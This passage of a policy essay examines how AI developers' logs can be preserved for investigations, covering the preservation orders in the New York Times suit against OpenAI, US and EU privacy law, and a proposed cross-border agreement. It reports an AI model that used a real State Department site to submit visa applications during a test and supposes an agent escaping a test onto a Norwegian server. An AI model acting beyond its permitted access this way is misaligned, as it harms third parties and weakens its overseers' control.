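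Staff time probably costs more than storage in most cases. Someone has to check that the request is genuine, find the log entries, exempt them from deletion and remember when the order expires. Finding the entries can be the hardest part. OpenAI (2025) explained in a November court filing that it compresses ChatGPT conversations before moving them to long-term storage, after which only a few details, such as the conversation's date, remain searchable. OpenAI said it would have to decompress billions of chats to find every one that mentions a particular phrase.

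The news plaintiffs say OpenAI's logs stay searchable for 30 days before the company deletes or compresses them. If so, an early request costs the company less and reduces the investigator's risk of losing the logs. A request that specifies an account and a date also costs less than one that contains only a sentence from a ransom note.

Outsiders can rarely check what a company says about the costs of preservation. In May 2025, an OpenAI engineer told the court that the company had no system for searching a large set of chats for specific content and that building one would be very expensive. According to the News Plaintiffs, the engineer's April 2026 testimony showed that OpenAI had already been searching large sets of chats. OpenAI rejects their account of the case. A government deciding whether a preservation request is too burdensome would also have to rely on the company for most of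 its information.

The convention does not specify who pays. With some exceptions, American law requires the government to reimburse a provider's reasonable costs of finding and copying the data that the government obtains. If the formal request never arrives, the company probably pays for preservation.

### The order to keep every deleted chat

The burden is far greater when an order has no clear limits. The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023, alleging that OpenAI had copied its articles to train models and that ChatGPT repeated them to users. The newspaper wanted chat logs to show how often ChatGPT did this. In February 2024, OpenAI told the newspaper that it was still deleting chats under its privacy policies. The publishers in the case asked the court in January 2025 to stop the deletions, but Magistrate Judge Ona Wang declined to order OpenAI to preserve all conversations.

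On 12 May 2025 the publishers wrote to the court again and accused OpenAI of deleting large batches of data in response to events in the lawsuit. The next day, before OpenAI had replied, Wang ordered it to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted". The order had no end date. Maatman, Donoho and Ryan write in *New York Federal Court’s OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies* that the order covered chats that users had asked OpenAI to delete and chats that privacy laws entitled them to have erased.

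OpenAI asked Wang to reconsider, and she refused on 16 May. She was concerned that people who used ChatGPT to get around the newspaper's paywall might delete those chats to hide it, so the remaining chats would make infringement look rarer than it was. At a hearing on 27 May, she supported OpenAI's proposal to test this by comparing samples of deleted and retained chats, but left the order in force for consumer ChatGPT and the API.

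In its formal objection of 3 June, OpenAI (2025) argued that it already kept tens of billions of consumer chats, more than enough for a representative sample. It said the publishers had no evidence that people who delete chats are more likely to infringe copyright, and had implicitly conceded that at least 99.994% of the chats were irrelevant. That claim about deletion applied even less to the API, where business customers could not select individual logs to delete. OpenAI also denied having destroyed data in response to the lawsuit.

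OpenAI estimated that full compliance would take months of engineering work, but it blacked out the cost in the public filing. It had already managed to save the text of new prompts and outputs soon after the order, so a large developer can suspend deletion fairly quickly, even if separating the data neatly takes longer.

OpenAI put more weight on the harm to users, who it said had confided their finances, relationships and business plans on the understanding that they could delete their chats. At least one person tried to join the case to object, but Wang rejected the attempt on procedural grounds. That left OpenAI to speak for hundreds of millions of users whose interests sometimes differed from its own. District Judge Sidney Stein rejected OpenAI's objection in late June.

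On 9 October 2025 the court approved an agreement negotiated by the two sides that released OpenAI from saving new chats as of 26 September, about four and a half months after the order began. Maatman and colleagues report that OpenAI had to keep the logs it had already set aside, but that the agreement excluded requests from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. OpenAI also had to continue preserving data from accounts listed in an appendix.

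The news publishers suing OpenAI allege that it kept deleting chats and took no real steps to comply with the order. OpenAI answered in August 2026 that the publishers were trying to "rewrite history", according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’* (2026).

An order like this could not come from Article 16 of the convention. The table compares it with the Lisbon prosecutor's request.

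| | Order of 13 May 2025 | Request in the hospital case |
|---|---|---|
| Type of case | Civil copyright lawsuit | Criminal investigation |
| Data | All consumer and API chats that OpenAI would otherwise have deleted | One account's records from nine days |
| Data created after the order | Included | Not included |
| Duration | Until the court decided otherwise | 90 days, and another 90 on renewal |
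| People affected | Potentially hundreds of millions | The account's owner and anyone who used the account |

In the convention's terms, most of what the New York Times order required was retention, because it covered chats that users had not yet written. Users angry about that order have a good argument against retention, but a much weaker one against preserving nine days of one account's records.

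### The dispute over 20 million chats

The publishers also wanted to read some of the chats OpenAI had kept, and in May 2025 they proposed a sample of more than 1.4 billion. OpenAI offered 20 million. The publishers asked the court for 120 million but eventually accepted 20 million. In August they chose the chats from a list that gave only basic details of each, and OpenAI began to decompress them and remove identifying information.

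In October the publishers wanted the whole sample, while OpenAI wanted to search it and hand over only the chats related to the publishers' articles. OpenAI pointed to the publishers' own estimate that 0.001% to 0.006% of chats were likely to be relevant, which is 200 to 1,200 chats in a sample of 20 million. News Plaintiffs (2025) called OpenAI's concern for privacy "simply a pretext" for withholding evidence.

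In November, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million chats, and in December she refused to reconsider (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs*, 2025). Stein upheld her decision on 5 January 2026. *When Chats Become Evidence* (Data Privacy and Security Insider, 2026) reports that Wang thought even chats without the publishers' content could matter to OpenAI's fair use defence. She relied on three protections for users: the sample was a tiny part of the tens of billions of chats, OpenAI had removed identifying details, and a protective order limited how the publishers could use the material. The publishers could search the sample but not copy or print irrelevant chats (Belanger, *News orgs win fight to access 20M ChatGPT logs*, 2026).

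Removing names does not always hide a person's identity, since someone who asks about a rare illness and mentions a small employer may still be easy to recognise. But removing too much makes the evidence useless. OpenAI used an AI tool that made over 19 billion redactions in the sample, more than a thousand per chat by the judge's rough count, and she called the result unusable. In March 2026 she ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, from before it introduced a filter against repeating protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). OpenAI says it has spent "hundreds of hours and millions of dollars" on providing evidence in the case. Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* that the publishers were still waiting for a ruling on their main claims in early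 November 2026.

News Plaintiffs say that OpenAI had to replace more than a million of the chats they had chosen, about 5% of the sample, because it had deleted them before copying them. It replaced another 731,402 because of a processing error. If this is right, identifying the exact records and telling the company about them was not enough to save them all, even under a court order. Criminal investigators therefore have good reason to ask a company to confirm that it has copied the records.

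### Is saving a copy a seizure?

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches and seizures. The American law professor Orin Kerr argues in *The Fourth Amendment Limits of Internet Content Preservation* (2021) that a provider acts as the government's agent when it copies an account at the government's request. He considers the copying a seizure even if no official ever reads the copy, because a user who can no longer erase the data has lost part of their control over it.

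A seizure normally requires probable cause, meaning good reason to expect evidence of a crime. In uncertain cases, Kerr would accept the lower standard of reasonable suspicion. Police could still freeze an account while they draft a warrant application, but they could not have one copied on a hunch. Section 2703(f) requires no suspicion, so many routine American requests would be unconstitutional if Kerr is right.

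The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, disagreed in *United States v. Rosenow* (2022). Investigators had asked Yahoo and Facebook to preserve the accounts of a man suspected of child sexual exploitation. The court found no seizure, because he could still use his accounts and the government could not see the data without further legal process. It also noted that he had accepted terms of service that allowed the companies to comply with such requests. Federal trial courts in California must follow this decision, but courts outside the circuit need not, and the Supreme Court has not settled the question.

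The court's answer doesn't fully address Kerr's objection. Someone who can read a chat but can't delete it has lost some control over it, and few people read the terms of service closely enough to have agreed in any real sense. The objection is strongest for saved ChatGPT conversations, which users expect to be able to delete, and weaker for abuse monitoring logs, where customers generally can't delete individual entries anyway.

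Requests under Article 29 should also be less vulnerable to legal challenge than purely American ones, because the facts that the Lisbon prosecutor has to include will often show reasonable suspicion, and sometimes probable cause. The United States could require its officials to check for that before they contact the company, but if the check took more than a day or two, the prosecutor could lose the logs.

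### What European data protection law allows

The EU's Court of Justice starts from a position closer to Kerr's. It treats storing communications data as an interference with private life, whether or not anyone looks at the data, though the interference can be lawful if it is proportionate. In its 2020 ruling, the court accepted quick preservation for dealing with serious crime and threats to national security. The convention's powers cover any crime, so an EU state that ordered a provider to preserve communications data over a minor offence might comply with the convention and still breach EU law.

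Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), storing personal data counts as processing it, so a company needs a legal ground to keep the data and must delete it when that ground no longer applies. A preservation order under the law of an EU state provides a ground, and a user's request for erasure does not override it. The convention's explanatory report notes that the EU's older data protection directives, since replaced, also generally required deletion but did not prevent states from preserving specified data for particular investigations.

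An American order is harder to justify under the GDPR, which recognises a legal obligation as a ground for keeping data only if the obligation comes from EU law or the law of a member state. If the US authorities tell the Californian company to keep a Portuguese user's chats, even at the request of a Portuguese prosecutor, the company may need another ground, such as its legitimate interest in obeying American law, and would have to weigh that against the user's interests. A request for one account should pass this test fairly easily, but an order to keep everyone's chats might not, which helps explain why the New York Times agreement excluded Europe. Until that agreement, OpenAI faced conflicting demands whenever a European user asked it to delete a chat.

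European users can also ask a company what data it holds about them. A complete answer could reveal that the company still has chats the user deleted a month earlier, and a suspect would infer that they were kept for an investigation. The GDPR lets EU and national laws restrict this right to protect criminal investigations, and a state that applies the convention's secrecy rule properly will need such a restriction. Section 2703(f) imposes no duty of secrecy, so it gives the Californian company little basis for withholding the information if the intruder asks.

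A company that keeps deleted chats only because of a preservation order could not train a model on them, because the GDPR generally limits the use of data to the purpose for which the company keeps it. If the preservation period ends without a formal request for the chats, that purpose ends too, and the company must delete them unless it has another lawful reason to keep them.

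## What would an agreement on preserving AI logs have to contain?

The Budapest Convention does not help with near misses that involve no crime. Suppose an AI agent escapes from a developer's test in California and spends 40 minutes on a shipping company's server in Norway before an engineer stops it, and it does no damage. A new agreement could let Norway have the logs preserved. Nobody appears to have proposed such an agreement, although several published ideas cover parts of it.

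### What others have proposed

The closest proposal on records is *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from the research organisation GovAI. It recommends that laws specify which data developers must preserve, extend mandatory reporting to near misses and internal tests, and require independent investigations of the most serious cases. Its example is the Hugging Face break-in. California officials said the incident fell below the state's reporting threshold, while OpenAI did notify the EU authorities. The brief covers American state law and EU law, and it does not recommend a way for one country to ask another to preserve particular logs.

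Other proposals concern contact between governments. *The World Is Not Prepared for an AI Emergency* calls on every country to name a contact point for AI emergencies, reachable day and night, similar to the one in Article 35. *Incident reporting* would have governments notify each other of serious incidents within 48 hours and say what failed and whether anyone has contained it. In May 2026, the Future Society, a think tank, proposed shared infrastructure for detecting and responding to AI incidents, and that October it proposed dedicated channels for warnings. Companies have their own plan, the Shared AI Findings Exchange. Cybersecurity Dive reports that its members would share information about incidents by set deadlines, such as 72 hours for notifying customers.

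Under any of these plans, Norway might hear about the incident sooner, but the logs could still expire while officials discussed it. The design below combines a contact network with a duty to save specified logs. It is original, and no government or organisation has endorsed it.

### The US-China channel and the Paris Call

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, and neither mentions evidence or logs in its sentence about the channel. A few days earlier, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) described a proposal for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. If the channel is limited to such incidents, a break-in at one hospital would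 probably not qualify.

The channel could still be useful for preservation, because a request sent through it would at least reach the Chinese government. A Chinese company would probably want that government's approval before saving anything for foreign investigators. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, a proposal written when no such channel existed, called for technically capable officials on both sides and agreed protocols. One of those protocols could be a standard message asking the other government to have certain logs saved.

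The Paris Call followed on 9 November 2026. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine countries as signatories, including France, Japan and the United Kingdom but not the United States or China, and nine companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. The signatories support rapid alert systems and want to share timely information about serious incidents and warning signs. They go no further on formal cooperation than recognising the value of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". The text does not mention evidence, logs or preservation. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French group CeSIA thinks the Call lacks teeth.

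That criticism is fair, but the companies that signed the Call could promise to save specified logs whenever a signatory government alerts them to an incident. Although nobody could enforce the promise, it would need no treaty, and two of the companies most likely to hold the logs have already signed.

### How securities regulators get records from abroad

Financial regulators have long had a similar problem. Suppose Portugal's securities regulator notices that someone bought shares through a New York broker the day before a takeover. The regulator can request the broker's records from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) under a memorandum that IOSCO, the international body of securities regulators, created in 2002.

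The Portuguese regulator describes the facts, the rule it thinks someone broke, and the records it needs. The SEC then uses its own powers to obtain them. The SEC may not refuse merely because the trade would have been legal in the United States, and no signatory may refuse on grounds of bank secrecy. To sign, a regulator must show that its national law lets it obtain and share the necessary records, including those that show who controlled an account and where the money went. About 130 regulators have signed, including China's.

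The memorandum improves on Article 29 because regulators can use it without a criminal case, and because a country with inadequate laws has to fix them before it joins. The T-CY found many Parties' preservation laws inadequate only after those countries had joined the Budapest Convention.

But the memorandum has no fast procedure for preservation. Financial regulators rarely need one, because the law already makes brokers keep their records for years. Investment firms in the EU, for example, must keep records of orders and trades for five years. If AI regulators copied the memorandum, they would often request logs that developers had already deleted. IOSCO's enhanced 2016 version adds telephone and internet records but leaves out the content of communications, which in an AI case would exclude the prompts.

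### How air accident investigators protect evidence

Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the main treaty on civil aviation, has rules for evidence that disappears quickly. ICAO, the UN agency that administers the convention, has 193 member states, including China and Russia. Investigations under Annex 13 aim only to prevent further accidents, not to assign blame. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) notes that the annex also requires investigations of near misses.

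Suppose a Norwegian airliner built in the United States is badly damaged while landing in Portugal. Portugal must guard the aircraft and photograph or otherwise record any evidence that might be lost. If Norway or the United States asks Portugal to leave the aircraft undisturbed until its own representative has inspected it, Portugal must do so as far as practicable. Such a request closely resembles a preservation request, and it does not require a crime. If the aircraft had instead flown home after a serious incident over Portugal, Norway would have to supply the flight recorder data when Portugal asked.

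Aviation law also requires large airliners to carry recorders, so that there is something to preserve. But evidence can still be lost if the recording time is too short. In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines jet shortly after take-off from Portland, Oregon. The cockpit voice recorder held only two hours of sound, which was all that American rules required, and it recorded over the event because nobody switched it off in time. ICAO's standard for newly built large airliners was already 25 hours, but states may depart from a standard if they notify ICAO.

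A state may release cockpit recordings for purposes other than accident investigation, such as a trial, only if its authorities decide that the benefit outweighs the likely harm to future investigations. A similar rule might make AI developers more willing to record and share what their agents do. Victims could reasonably object that the best evidence of a company's negligence might be in the protected records.

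The comparison with aviation is limited because most of the evidence from a crash is in the country that investigates, whereas most of the evidence from the incident in Norway would be in California. An AI agreement would therefore have to place its heaviest duties on the developer's country, which may also have the strongest reason to protect the developer.

### What should trigger a request?

The simplest choice is to keep the convention's requirement of a criminal investigation, though this would leave Norway without a remedy. Police and courts know how to apply the requirement, and it prevents officials from having logs saved out of curiosity about a foreign company.

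At the other extreme, a regulator's suspicion could be enough. Regulators could then act before anyone was hurt, and would not have to prove facts that only the logs can show. But a government could also harass a foreign rival of its own AI industry, or have a critic's conversations saved on a pretext.

A serious incident is probably the best trigger for preserving logs, if the definition does not require harm. *Incident reporting* suggests numerical thresholds, such as economic losses above $200,000 or serious harm to more than one person. These are easy to apply, but an incident may not meet any of them if an engineer stops the agent in time. Gomez and colleagues would add a short list of events that count whether or not anyone has confirmed harm: an AI system helps someone towards a weapon of mass destruction, someone steals a model's weights, or a developer loses control of a system.

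They tested their criteria on ten incidents. Five called for international coordination, two for an alert to other countries, and three for no international response. One of those three was an alleged terrorist plot involving the poison ricin. Police would want any AI logs in such a case, whether or not other governments needed to act, and Article 29 already lets them request preservation. For non-criminal cases, the bar for preservation should also be lower than the bar for coordinated action. An incident that warrants only an alert should qualify, because saving a few logs takes little effort and officials can withdraw the request later.

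*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer 2026) describes a borderline case. Anthropic was testing a model on a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications there between May and August 2026. The department processed none of them. If the website had belonged to another government, that government would have suffered almost no harm but could reasonably have wanted to know what had happened. The agreement should allow it to request preservation of the logs, because Anthropic had not meant the model to use the real site.

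### Who may ask?

Allowing only police and prosecutors to request preservation would limit abuse, and the existing contact points know how to check that a police request is genuine. But a safety institute or accident investigator is more likely to understand the logs, and may be the only body with a reason to investigate. Victims often know about an incident first, as Hugging Face did. But they may also be the developer's competitors or future opponents in court, so they should have to persuade a public authority to make the request.

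Each country could publish a short list of authorities that may make requests, and other members could check those authorities' legal powers in advance, as IOSCO does. Intelligence agencies should not be on the list. All requests would pass through one 24/7 contact point in each country. Using the existing Article 35 offices would save money, but many of them are police units and may give low priority to a request with no suspect. The agreement should therefore set a deadline, such as 24 hours, for forwarding each request to the company.

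### Which records should a standard request list?

A long list of record types helps outsiders ask for records whose names they don't know. But they may be tempted to tick every box, which would include trade secrets and other people's conversations. The standard request should cover records of the event itself, and an authority that also wants training logs or model weights should have to give a separate reason.

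The request should also list the most short-lived evidence first. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026) advise investigators to start with the evidence that will disappear soonest, as long as they can reach it. For an agent, this often means collecting the workspace files first, then the transcripts, then the saved model. They also warn that a provider may update a model without announcing it, so that nobody can repeat the test later. The request should therefore ask which exact version ran.

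Records of the agent's tools are easy to forget. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends that developers record a tool's state, such as the contents of a shopping cart, before, during and after the agent uses it. In the Norwegian case, those records could show whether the agent changed a setting and then changed it back.

### How long should the company keep them?

An investigator would want the company to keep everything until the investigation ends, which can easily take a year. But if the logs contain a user's conversations, every extra month prolongs the intrusion on someone who may have done nothing wrong. Australia's rule would be a fair compromise. The authority would have to end the preservation if it had not formally requested disclosure by day 180.

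The contact point could send one reminder on day 150. If no formal request followed, the company would return to its normal deletion schedule and the contact point would record the request as lapsed. These records would give governments figures on abandoned requests, which the Budapest Convention has never produced.

The agreement also needs its own procedure for disclosure, because mutual legal assistance is for criminal cases. Giving the foreign authority copies of the logs would allow the most thorough investigation but carry the greatest risk of leaks. A safer option is to let the authority's experts read the logs at the company's offices, as OpenAI allowed outside researchers to do. The experts should be able to choose which records they read and publish their findings without the company's approval, leaving out only what a neutral official agrees is secret.

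### Who should pay, and what if the logs disappear?

Under the agreement, the company could pay the small cost of saving ordinary logs, and the requesting authority could contribute above an agreed amount. Mutual assistance treaties commonly leave ordinary costs with the state that carries out the request and have the two states negotiate unusual ones. If the requesting country paid for everything, its officials would send fewer careless requests, but poorer countries might not send any. If the company paid for everything, a foreign authority could ask for a hundred saved versions of a large model at no cost to itself.

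Penalties are harder to set. A small fine will not deter a company from deleting logs that could make it lose a billion-dollar lawsuit, while a very large fine for every loss would punish honest mistakes and encourage companies to record less. The penalty should therefore depend on intent. Deliberate deletion should be a crime for the person responsible, and should allow a court to assume that the logs were unfavourable to the company. Careless loss should bring a fine related to turnover. The fine should be lower if the company reports the loss promptly, for the same reason that GovAI recommends trying out legal protection for developers who report incidents early and candidly.

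Preservation rules alone would not penalise a company that never kept logs, so members would also need to require logging, at least for internal tests of agents that can hack.

### Who should check the requests?

A judge could approve each request before the company saves anything. This would give users the best protection and reduce the risk that an American court treats the copying as an unlawful seizure. But if approval took a week, some logs would be gone. Without any check, nobody would notice if a government routinely had companies save journalists' chats.

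The agreement should probably require the company to save the logs on the day a request arrives, then give an independent reviewer in the company's country 14 days to confirm or cancel the request. If the reviewer cancelled it, the company would delete the copy. The reviewer should also publish yearly totals for each requesting country, so that patterns of abuse are visible. Where a country's constitution requires grounds for suspicion before anyone copies a user's data, that country's contact point would have to check for those grounds before the company saved the logs. Logs of a developer's internal tests rarely raise this problem.

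### A model request

The request below is for the incident in Norway, supposing it happened on 4 May 2027. The Norwegian institute and its powers are imaginary. A standard form could borrow criteria for describing the facts of an incident from the OECD's *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, which sets out 29.

| Item | Text of the request |
|---|---|
| From | National AI safety institute, Oslo, through Norway's 24/7 contact point, 6 May 2027 |
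| Custodian | The developer, by name, at its address in California |
| Event | On 4 May 2027, from 09:20 to 10:00 UTC, an automated agent entered a shipping company's server in Norway without permission. |
| Trigger | Apparent loss of control of an AI system. We have not confirmed any damage. |
| Link to the custodian | The server recorded the attached internet address, which belongs to the developer, and the attached session number. |
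| Save first | Files in the agent's workspace, if they still exist |
| Save next | The agent's transcripts, commands, tool records and messages to other agents, from 3 May 00:00 to 5 May 24:00 UTC |
| Also save | Safety alerts about the agent and the staff's responses, the name of the model version, its instructions and settings |
| Not requested | Training data, model weights, and the prompts of customers unconnected with the event |
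| Period | 180 days from the day of saving. If you save the records today, until 2 November 2027. |
| Reply within 24 hours | State which items you have saved, which you have lost and which you never recorded. Send a hash of each saved file, but no contents. |
| Secrecy | None required. You may inform your staff and the public. |
| Use | Safety investigation only. A prosecutor who wants the records must make a separate request. |
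| Review | The independent reviewer in the United States will confirm or cancel this request by 20 May 2027. |

The required reply is the main improvement on current American practice, under which an investigator may not learn for months whether any data exists. The requirement is easier to justify here because the logs concern the developer's own test. If the logs belonged to a customer, even confirming that an account existed would reveal something about a person, so the reviewer should approve that confirmation first.

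If someone at the developer might destroy the evidence, the line on secrecy would also have to change, and the authority should involve the police.

### Four ways to adopt it

An agreement could take several legal forms, and the quickest of them would cover the least.

| Route | Legal steps | Who could take part | What it would leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-CY guidance note | The T-CY drafts and adopts the note, and no parliament has to ratify it | All Parties to the Budapest Convention, without a new obligation | Investigations without a crime, records nobody kept, and countries outside the convention |
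| New protocol to the convention | The T-CY prepares a draft, the Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers adopts it, and states sign and ratify | Parties to the convention | Countries outside the convention, and any Party that has not ratified |
| Arrangement between AI regulators | Regulators sign a memorandum, after their parliaments grant any missing powers | Any country whose regulator can order preservation | Countries without such a regulator, and any binding duty to help |
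| Matching national laws | Each parliament lets its authorities preserve logs for foreign authorities that offer the same | Any country | A duty to help, and common rules unless the laws share their wording |

A guidance note would be the easiest start. The Council of Europe's *T-CY Workplan* (2025) reports that the committee has adopted 14 notes, and its draft programme for 2026 and 2027 includes preparing more. A note could say when an AI company counts as a service provider and list the AI records that investigators may want. The committee could also add fields for a model version and an agent session to its optional request form. These steps would help the Lisbon prosecutor but not the institute in Oslo.

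A protocol could create new duties and extend preservation to non-criminal investigations, but it would be slow to negotiate and bring into force. Negotiations on the Second Additional Protocol began in 2017, and that protocol is still not in force. The officials who attend the T-CY also work mainly on criminal justice, and might reasonably doubt that safety investigations belong in their treaty.

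Regulators could move faster. Chatham House makes a similar point about crisis planning. It says that organisations can use their own protocols without waiting for states to agree, and that the UN's digital technology office could write some for cross-border AI incidents. But few AI regulators can help each other yet. The EU's AI Office could not use its power to make companies retain data just because Norway asked, and the United States has no federal AI regulator comparable to the SEC.

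Matching national laws avoid the need for a treaty or an equivalent regulator in every country. American securities law, for example, allows the SEC to investigate at a foreign regulator's request even if the conduct would be legal in the United States. The SEC must first consider whether the foreign regulator would help it in return and whether helping would harm the American public interest. Congress could write a similar rule for AI logs and name the office that would apply it. Other countries would then have a reason to pass their own versions, because American investigators will sometimes need logs from them too.

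This route has the largest immediate benefit, since a single American law would reach many of the leading developers. The United States could still refuse any request it disliked, or repeal the law after an election. A treaty would offer more security, but only if the United States ratified it.

The American government has begun to set up part of what such a law would need. Hoefer reports that in October 2026 the White House's task force on AI told developers to disclose incidents immediately, and put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing the reporting process. Requiring developers to save the logs of every reported incident would be a small addition to that process. If the developer had reported the agent's escape under such a requirement, it would already have saved the logs when Norway's request arrived.
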